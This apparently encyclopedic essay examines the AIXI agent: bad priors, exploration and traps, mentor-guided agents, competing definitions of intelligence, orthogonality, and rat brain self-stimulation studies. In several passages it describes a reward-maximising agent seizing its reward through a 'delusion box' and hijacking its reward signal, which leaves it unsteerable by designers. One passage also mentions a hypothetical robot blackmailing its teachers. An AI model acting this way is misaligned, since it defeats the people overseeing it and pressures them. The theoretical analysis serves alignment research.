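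They also describe an indifference prior, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program on the underlying machine begins with a secret key of $m$ bits, and all keys have equal weight. Each bit decides whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions in one cycle. Learning what left did in the first cycle doesn't tell the agent whether left and right will be swapped in the second, so every policy looks equally good to the agent. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a third bad prior that stops the bounded version, AIXI*tl*, from taking any action.

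Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to dismiss the priors as too contrived to matter. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the stable ranking he wanted does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short extra program in each direction. This rule can still allow dogmatic machines. For the robot above, moving from the standard machine to the dogmatic one makes every ordinary program at most 3 bits longer. In the other direction, most of the extra length describes the routine, which may be simple.

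The theorems show that bad machines exist, but not how often a reasonable designer would pick one. They do refute Hutter's early view that the choice of machine hardly matters.

### What happens to AIXI's claims to be optimal

The same trick can make any version of AIXI score badly on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. If its first action is to press left, for example, we can choose a universal machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where pressing left first earns 0 for ever and any other first action earns 1 for ever. On the measure defined by this machine, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that always presses right scores at least 0.99.

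Leike and Hutter also prove that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum on any given version of the measure. With another choice of universal Turing machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI's top score therefore depends on using the same machine for the agent and the measure.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a result that does not depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy meets this condition, even that of a robot that always presses left. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads up to the point where they first act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot dominate the policy.

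Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no non-trivial optimality result remains that is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. This weakens the definition under which AIXI is the most intelligent agent, which matters for arguments from AIXI about what general intelligence must be like.

### Why AIXI stops looking

A less demanding hope is that an agent may start badly but will learn in the end. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made this precise. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\mu$,

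$$V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$, $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the value of continuing with the agent's policy, and $V_\mu^{*}$ is the value of the best possible policy from the same position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between these two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so an agent that meets it can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

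Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), and extended the result to any agent that plans as AIXI does from a fixed prior. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. After that, some other computable environment is consistent with everything AIXI will ever see but contains a better action that AIXI will never take.

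This can happen without a dogmatic prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. Each cycle's reward counts 10% less than the previous cycle's. Going left always gives a reward of 0.5. Going right gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to right never giving a reward, 1/4 to right giving a reward from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting cycles.

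At first an experiment is worth it. A failed try costs the first cycle's reward, which carries a tenth of the total weight, and leaves 0.45. Trying right is therefore worth at least 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for left. But suppose the agent tries right in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that right never pays is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

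The agent stays with left from then on. If right starts to give the higher reward in cycle 1,000, the agent gets half of the available reward for the rest of time. It has made no error by its own standards, because the gamble was a poor one given what it knew.

### What it takes to keep learning

Part of the difficulty is not specific to AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter point out that for any computable deterministic policy, someone can write an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent never receives any reward, although the maximum is always available. They also prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounting is computable. Some very far-sighted agents, such as one whose planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, cannot be even weakly asymptotically optimal.

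An agent can avoid some of these results by exploring at random, but simple kinds of random exploration are not enough. Suppose an agent explores in cycle $t$ with probability $1/t$, and a valuable opportunity appears only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, the agent explores during an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 of these opportunities, and it may well miss them all.

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that do better.

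| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true for a while | Weak |
| BayesExp | Looks for information in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold | Weak |
| Inq | Explores at random, with a higher chance the more it expects to learn | Strong, if its horizon is bounded |

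Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). It escapes the earlier impossibility result because it acts at random. Its chance of exploring in any one cycle can shrink towards zero, so that exploring barely reduces its reward, but it never stops exploring for good. They left open whether more far-sighted agents can have the same guarantee.

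These agents are less bound by their priors. A Thompson sampling agent with the dogmatic robot's beliefs will draw a hypothesis other than the gloomy one about one time in five. If that hypothesis recommends something new, the agent will do it. The agent then either learns at once that the gloomy hypothesis is false and rules it out for good or, if the hypothesis is true, earns 0 forever.

This second agent still counts as a success by the definition above. Once every action gives a reward of 0, the best policy also gets 0, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this oddity in 2011 and said it seemed unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

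### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen and colleagues turned the oddity into a theorem about every asymptotically optimal agent. The theorem needs a definition of persistent danger. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and following some computable course of action from there for a fixed number of steps causes the event with at least a fixed probability. For example, being wrecked is accessible infinitely often to a robot that passes the top of a staircase every day, if rolling forward from there for five time steps has a 1% chance of wrecking it.

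The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. The environment can still give occasional rewards of 1, as long as the agent cannot get near-maximal reward for ever.

Under these assumptions, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The first of the proof's two parts shows that the agent must try everything.

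1. Suppose the robot rolls towards the stairs only seven times in its life.
2. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the robot does this an eighth time, and then pays 1 for ever. A program can generate this environment, so the agent must eventually do well there too.
3. The robot never makes the eighth attempt. It therefore sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
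4. In the second environment, heaven is within reach each time the robot passes the stairs. The robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because the true environment has no heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

The same reasoning rules out every other finite number of attempts, so the robot rolls towards the stairs infinitely often. (The full proof builds up the five-step sequence one step at a time.) The second part is arithmetic. If each attempt has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Over an unlimited number of attempts, the probability of survival is zero.

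The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, so the dangerous situation might still recur, but in a share of cycles that tends to zero.

A harmless delusion box that gives a reward of 1 forever is a heaven, so the general theorem, which assumes that no heaven is accessible, does not apply in a world with such a box. Cohen and colleagues add, however, that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible.

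"Incapacitated" is the more doubtful half of the title. Cohen and colleagues use the word for an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that for a person or an autopilot this would mean a huge loss of ability, and give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm. But a robot might also become unable to destroy itself because its owners fenced off the stairs and armoured its computer, and calling that robot incapacitated would be odd. The theorem also concerns an endless life and gives no time by which destruction or incapacitation must happen, so an agent that explores rarely might do useful work for a very long time first.

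### What every such agent shares

The theorem applies to any agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whatever its prior and however it plans or explores. That makes it the broadest support so far for the shared-feature view. But it does not apply to some universal agents, including AIXI, which may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour.

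The dogmatic robot and the curious one fail in opposite ways, and together they illustrate a dilemma that every agent faces. An agent that is not asymptotically optimal has a real chance, in some computable environment, of continuing to miss reward that it could still get. An asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous world without a heaven will keep trying things until one destroys it or none can. Replacing the prior may fix the dogmatic robot, as the design-specific view would predict, but no change of parts removes the dilemma, because any agent is either asymptotically optimal or not.

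The second side of the theorem is more alarming than the first, because an agent on the first side might fall short only in environments quite unlike ours, while the danger on the second side arises in the world where the agent operates. The theorem also doesn't support the idea that general agents seize their reward or seek power. Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as an accidental result of exploration.

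People face the same choice. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and would never know.

### Aiming lower, with help

If asymptotic optimality is fatal, an obvious response is to drop the requirement. Lattimore and Hutter suggested a weaker aim, or good behaviour in a very large class of environments instead of all computable ones. They also noted that in practice people care about how an agent behaves soon, not in the limit. AIXI already meets one weaker standard, since it does as well as possible on average by its own prior, but that standard permits the dogmatic robot.

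Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that aims to match a mentor's performance and never explores by itself. It sometimes lets the mentor act, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, and that its chance of letting the mentor act falls to zero. The proof assumes that the horizon is bounded and that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers.

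They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The three curious agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment is a fair illustration of the theorem, but the hard part of the problem is finding the traps, and the mentor already knew where they all were.

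Even with such a mentor, Mentee is not safe. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but the rest of the time it acts on its own beliefs, and a mistaken generalisation could still lead it over a cliff. A mentor who could veto dangerous actions would make it safer, provided the mentor always recognised them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a mentor would in complex environments, where a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them.

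Vanessa Kosoy has studied a stricter arrangement for worlds with a finite number of fully visible states. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy stays finite. The method doesn't extend to general environments, where the same state may never occur twice.

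Another response is to make the agent cautious. Some agents choose the plan with the highest reward in the worst case they still find credible, and others take only actions they can probably undo. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, extends caution to risks that nobody has identified in advance.

Caution worsens the other side of the dilemma by making an agent less willing to explore. Suppose the robot whose routine earns 0.3 gives the gloomy hypothesis a probability of only 5%, and expects 0.5 from a deviation if the hypothesis is false. AIXI would value the deviation at 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is more than 0.3, and try it. A robot that judged plans by the worst credible case, and counted 5% as credible, would value the deviation at 0 and keep to its routine. A cautious agent therefore needs some other way to learn, such as a mentor.

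### Worlds without traps

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the dilemma by assuming that no mistake is permanent. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter note that if an agent considers only ergodic environments of a standard kind, and its horizon grows without limit, then planning as AIXI does is strongly asymptotically optimal. Such an agent can't adopt the gloomy hypothesis, because it doesn't consider any environment where punishment lasts forever.

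Thompson sampling also has a stronger guarantee when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's regret then grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the beginning, so early mistakes count. For example, if regret is 100 after 1,000 cycles and 200 after 10,000, the average loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02 per cycle.

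Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to arrange a world where a child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. They suggest that we may need a theory of parenting for artificial agents too. The protection has to come from the environment, because an agent that merely assumes it can recover from anything is no longer a universal agent. It would expect to be able to climb back up after falling off a real cliff.

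## Does behaving this way disqualify an agent as a general intelligence?

An agent that seizes its reward signal, ignores its own hardware or never tests a bad belief does not seem very clever. The disqualification view turns this impression into an argument:

1. AIXI would behave in one of these ways.
2. A general intelligence would not behave in that way.
3. Therefore, AIXI is not a general intelligence.

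The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is well supported under certain conditions. For example, AIXI will use a delusion box only after it comes to suspect that one exists. Premise 2 depends on what "general intelligence" means, and the usual definitions differ on which failures matter.

### Intelligence as reward across environments

Legg and Hutter arrived at their definition by comparing what psychologists had said about human intelligence. Most of the statements describe someone who succeeds at a goal in partly unfamiliar surroundings, without specifying the goal. *Universal Intelligence* quotes Robert Sternberg, for instance, who defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in your life. Legg and Hutter represent all such goals by a reward.

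Their measure caps total reward at 1. Suppose, then, that a cleaning robot can earn at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and that cleaning earns half of each cycle's maximum.

| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Cleans for ever | 0.5 |
| Cleans for three cycles, then uses the delusion box | 0.5625 |
| Uses the delusion box from the start | 1 |

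In this environment, the sooner a robot stops cleaning, the more intelligent it counts as.

Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem. They write that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, their framework "would become meaningless", because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment. But the environment can be any computable process, including one where the agent's actions change how its reward is calculated.

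Scoring the robots by how clean the floor is would reverse the ranking, but it would measure a reward maximiser against a goal the agent never had. A fairer test would give the agent the goal of a clean floor, and an equally capable agent with that goal would have no reason to use the box. Premise 2 is therefore false for wireheading under Legg and Hutter's definition.

The measure also leaves out most of what can happen to a physical machine, because no environment can alter the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists AIXI's inability to modify itself among the framework's unrealistic assumptions, along with perfect memory and enormous computing resources.

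An untested bad belief can cost AIXI its top score only if the measure uses a different universal machine from AIXI's own.

### Limited resources and quick learning

The computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI lacks knowledge but has unlimited computing power, so it fails this definition whether or not it would wirehead.

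Legg and Hutter call adding a limited-resources condition to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If physics limits every machine, the definition doesn't need to mention that limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They also point out that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

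The rat is a good objection to dividing intelligence by brain size, but Wang's definition instead requires an agent to cope with limited resources by deciding which facts to ignore, which calculations to skip and when to stop thinking. AIXI never has to make these decisions, so its success at other tasks is no evidence that it could. Anyone who considers this skill essential to general intelligence has a reason to deny that AIXI qualifies, but the same reason would apply to a version of AIXI that never touched its reward signal.

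The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, takes a similar view and explains why good performance alone is not enough to show intelligence. Even a lookup table can predict accurately given enough examples, because it will already have seen every case. A more intelligent system needs fewer examples to work out what caused them.

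Using the delusion box is not a sign of low intelligence on this definition. An agent that discovers from a few trials how to set its reward to 1 has learned quickly. It may learn little afterwards, but only because it has no reason to, and the definition concerns how well it can learn.

An untested bad belief is more damaging, because it may stop the agent from learning a skill that a single attempt would have taught it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge researchers to treat learning as endless adaptation instead of a search that ends with a solution. Such a belief also counts against AIXI on this view, because AIXI can stop trying anything that would change its beliefs, even though it never stops updating them.

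### Comparison with people

Other definitions use people as the standard. In 2012, Hutter defined the AI problem as building systems that can solve a wide range of problems "generally regarded to require human-level intelligence". *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls its sealed-room agent human-level because it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whatever the task. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter object that a computer could pass such tests with a separate program for each type of question and be nearly useless at anything else.

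Whether wireheading counts against AIXI as a general intelligence depends on whether we compare reward or finished work. An AIXI that uses the delusion box gets more reward than a person who keeps cleaning, but the person ends up with a cleaner floor. AIXI's ignorance of its own hardware clearly counts against it, since people generally understand that a heavy object could kill them. A bad belief that AIXI never tests counts against it only if a person in the same position would have tested it.

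| Definition of intelligence | Seizing the reward | Ignoring its own hardware | Never testing a bad belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning reward across all computable environments | Raises the score | Mostly not measured | Depends on the universal machine |
| Adapting with limited knowledge and resources | Makes no difference, since AIXI already fails | Counts against the agent | Counts against the agent |
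| Learning new skills efficiently | Does not count against the agent | Counts if the agent cannot learn about damage | Counts against the agent |
| Matching people | Counts if the comparison is of finished work | Counts against the agent | Counts if people would have tested it |

### Usefulness to a designer

Comparing finished work makes the designer's standard part of the definition of intelligence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* does this openly. According to Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, people want an artificial general intelligence that can solve any solvable task and that they can steer towards a particular one.

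Designers are meant to steer an agent that maximises expected reward by making sure that completing their task earns more reward than anything else it could do. This condition fails once the agent can take control of the reward signal. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it would eventually hijack its reward.

Suppose a designer puts two copies of AIXI in separate buildings that are identical except that one contains a delusion box. The copy without the box learns to clean the floor, while the other learns to use the box and leaves the floor dirty. Both have the same ability to learn and plan, but the designer can steer only the one without the box.

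A definition of general intelligence that requires steerability can exclude AIXI on the grounds that it wireheads. Steerability is a sensible requirement for a machine someone wants to put to work, but it would be strange to apply it to people. An engineer who refuses every job she is offered may be a useless employee, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

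A different objection applies even if nobody can tamper with the reward. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that traditional reinforcement learning "probably will not lead to AGI" because its rewards are real numbers, and real numbers cannot represent some tasks correctly.

The problem is the Archimedean property of the real numbers. If you keep going up in steps of at least some fixed size, you eventually pass any number. Suppose there were an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. If each song in the series scored at least 1 point more than the last, the scores would eventually pass the best song's score. To keep them below it, the designer would have to make the steps shrink towards zero. A composing agent would then get almost the same reward for songs that differ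 significantly in beauty.

Beauty may not work like this, so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Adding the axiom that these axioms are consistent gives a significantly stronger theory, and repeating this produces an endless series of theories. Another theory can prove that the whole series is consistent, which makes it significantly stronger than every member. Real-valued rewards cannot correctly represent the strength of all these theories. Alexander thinks an AGI should at least be able to understand and attempt the task of writing strong theories.

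Replacing an infinite reward with a very large finite one can change which action an agent prefers. Alexander illustrates this with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. Suppose a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After press 1,048,576, the agent must press blue another 1,048,576 times to get the next million. The same number of red presses would give it more, so it switches to red, although the blue button was meant to be infinitely better.

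The designer could prevent this by making the blue rewards grow. Alexander objects that this builds the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the designer fully understands such a simple environment.

His proof needs infinitely many levels of quality, but AIXI in its basic form has a finite lifetime and a finite set of possible percepts, so it can face only finitely many histories. Real numbers can rank these with a clear gap between each and the next. However, they cannot represent the rule that no ordinary benefit justifies even the smallest risk of a patient's death. If a death loses the agent 1,000,000 points, it will accept a one-in-two-million chance of that death for a benefit of 1 point, because the expected loss is half a point. But many doctors would accept such a risk too, so it is doubtful that general intelligence requires the stricter rule.

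Alexander also suggests fixing this by taking rewards from a number system that includes infinite values. His objection therefore supports the design-specific view more than the disqualification view, since the part of the design he blames could be replaced.

The reward hypothesis is the broader claim that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Abel and colleagues call it a dogma, although they credit it with many of the field's successes. They report that in 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. If a goal is a set of preferences among outcomes, a reward based on the current state can express it only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns the timing of rewards.

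One axiom requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, even if it is indifferent between them. A person may be unable to do this for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Another axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of choices like these:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
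| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer A in the first choice and B in the second. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the values of winning $1 million and $5 million, and let winning nothing have value 0. The first preference requires $u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1$, or $0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5$. The second requires $0.10\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1$, so no pair of values satisfies both.

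AIXI's reward can depend on the whole history, which makes it more flexible than a reward based only on the current state. But AIXI still maximises the expected value of a number, so it cannot have the preferences in Allais's example. This limits the goals a designer can give it but not what it can learn. An AIXI rewarded for predicting people's choices could learn to predict the choices in that example.

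Abel and colleagues conclude only that researchers should recognise the limits of a single reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals. Someone who wanted to disqualify AIXI on these grounds would also have to show that a general intelligence must be able to hold every kind of goal people hold.

### Software and its interpreter

Bennett objects mainly to the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. A program does nothing until something interprets it, and a different interpreter can make the same program behave differently. He represents an agent's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world. The claim that AIXI is optimal concerns only $f_1$, but success depends on all three.

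AIXI's interpreter is the universal machine that determines how long each program is. Bennett relies on Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's top score depends on this machine. He thinks talk of intelligent software, both in AIXI's case and throughout AI, makes the mistake of treating the program as a mind separate from its hardware. He calls this mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

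Bennett's alternative describes the mind as part of the environment. A learner gets examples of correct behaviour and, from the rules that fit them, chooses the least specific, meaning the one compatible with the most possible statements about the world. Bennett argues that a learner could not learn more from the same number of examples by choosing in any other way, and he uses this to set what he calls an objective upper limit on intelligence.

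That limit also depends on the choice to treat every task as equally likely, which Bennett defends by arguing that the environment does not favour any goal. It holds only for a fixed "abstraction layer", the finite set of facts that a particular system, such as one computer, can represent. Fixing the layer is defensible as a description of a real machine, but a different machine may have a different limit.

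Alexander doubts that any real-valued score can measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter had complained that critics who called their equation obviously wrong could never explain why, and Alexander offers a reason. He claims only that there might plausibly be an endless series of AGIs, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another AGI significantly more intelligent than all of them. Legg–Hutter scores never exceed 1, so the gaps between successive scores would have to shrink towards zero while the real differences in intelligence stayed large.

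These objections weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, but they don't show that it lacks general intelligence. Bennett's objection applies to any claim about software considered apart from its hardware, including claims about agents that never wirehead.

### Would a real intelligence see that its goal was mistaken?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent could understand physics, people and its own history and still devote itself to keeping a number high, though many people find this hard to believe. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

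Critics of this position include the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The two sides disagree about whether a real intelligence would recognise that such a goal was a mistake. Rob Bensinger replies to the critics that an agent could know what we meant without caring about it.

Hutter's robot blackmails its teachers to get better marks, and to do that well, it has to predict what they want and fear. It could know exactly what they hoped for when they built it. But AIXI's action rule uses such knowledge only to predict reward, so that knowledge cannot change what the agent maximises.

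The critics' intuition is easier to understand in the case of a person. Suppose an office assistant is told to keep an inbox empty and deletes every message unread. This seems stupid because we assume he wants to help his employer, or at least keep his job. If he is leaving that afternoon and wants revenge, the same action is malicious but not stupid. AIXI has no aim beyond its reward, so seizing that reward does not defeat any other aim.

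Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and distinguishes this from a richer idea of rationality. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore very intelligent. In his view, an agent could also be very intelligent while lacking the faculty needed to understand objective moral facts, if there are any.

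The answer depends largely on Bostrom's definition. One could reasonably argue that a fully general intelligence must also be able to judge which goals are worth having. AIXI can't do this, because nothing in its action rule evaluates the reward itself. But this requirement would disqualify AIXI for its fixed goal even if it never wireheaded. It would also disqualify the knowledge-seeking agent and the chess player that refuses to replace its utility function.

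Universal agents are strong evidence, at least in theory, against the claim that good judgement about goals comes automatically with enough skill at prediction and planning. Combining AIXI's prior and planning method with any of a very wide range of utility functions gives a well-defined agent. Nobody can run these agents, so they don't show which goals real machines will acquire. Bostrom points out that his orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

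He prefers the narrower meaning because people who want to know what a machine will do need to know how well it can predict and plan. An agent could fail demanding standards of rationality and still have enormous influence on the world.

### A model for a restricted setting

Wyeth once set out to rebut almost every criticism of AIXI. He later called that a drastic overstatement, and he now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He still defends AIXI as an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting. He thinks the reward input reflects the period when AIXI was devised, and that other utility functions can replace it.

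He sees the failures as a reason to study AIXI more closely. If a model works well in some circumstances and fails in others, finding exactly where it fails can show what a better model needs. He compares this to complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require and often turn obstacles into new results. He would like to know, for example, the smallest change to AIXI that would make self-improvement possible.

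This defence concedes part of the disqualification view. A good model of prediction and planning may be a poor model of a complete general intelligence, because a physical agent must also maintain its hardware and ration its computation. This does not imply that an agent with AIXI's goal would be bad at prediction and planning.

Wyeth disagrees with those who take Leike and Hutter's results on bad priors as proof that AIXI is not truly general. He argues that the choice of universal machine gives the agent some initial knowledge, that it is reasonable to avoid an experiment that seems too dangerous, and that people can correct AIXI's mistaken beliefs by giving it a suitable record of actions and results.

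The dogmatic robot shows how this could work. If its owners force it to deviate from its routine once and it receives a reward of 0.5, the gloomy hypothesis is falsified and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0. Hutter likewise expects an AIXI robot to need a teacher at first, as the young of higher animals need care in a safe place. Without a teacher, he says, it would run out of battery. A human baby could not survive alone either, but people don't conclude from this that it lacks the makings of general intelligence.

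A teacher cannot help every AIXI agent. Under the indifference prior, the agent cannot use what its actions have done in the past to predict what they will do next, so it would act well only by luck, whatever its teacher showed it. It cannot learn even to press a button that has always produced a reward, although it has a universal prior and meets the definition of AIXI.

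## What do animals and people do when they can trigger reward directly?

People are the least disputed example of general intelligence. If they seize their own reward whenever they can, wireheading cannot disqualify AIXI as a general intelligence without disqualifying them too. If most of them decline, proponents of the shared-feature view have to explain why. But human behaviour tests either view only if something in the brain does what reward does in AIXI, and this is less certain than the word "wireheading" suggests.

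### Fifteen rats and a lever

James Olds noticed by accident that a rat kept returning to the place where it had last received an electric shock to its brain. He had put the rat, which had an electrode in its brain, into an open field and was giving it quarter-second shocks with a hand-held button (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner then tested whether rats would work for the shocks (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954).

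They implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever. For three hours a day, pressing the lever sent a current through the electrode. For the next 30 minutes it did nothing. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the share of intervals in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site, including these:

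| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

At the last site, the rats pressed only when the current was off, so the current there probably acted as a punishment. Olds and Milner thought the reward from stimulating the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, had extreme control over the animal. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes them as describing this control as "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

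The percentages don't measure how fast the rats pressed, since a rat could score 100% with 120 presses an hour. The famous rates come from later work, reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). A rat that got no current pressed about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. It was about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in part of the midbrain.

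To test whether rats pressed the pedal only out of a compulsion that came from being shut in a small box with it, Olds made hungry rats run through a maze to reach it. On the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days, because they had learned where the stimulation was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

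### Did the rats starve?

In many retellings, the rats press until they die. Yampolskiy (2014) writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to premature death.

Olds's own results varied more than that, depending on where the electrode was. In his 48-hour sessions, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain got enough and slowed down, even at the septal site, where the effect had looked so overwhelming in 1954. One rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

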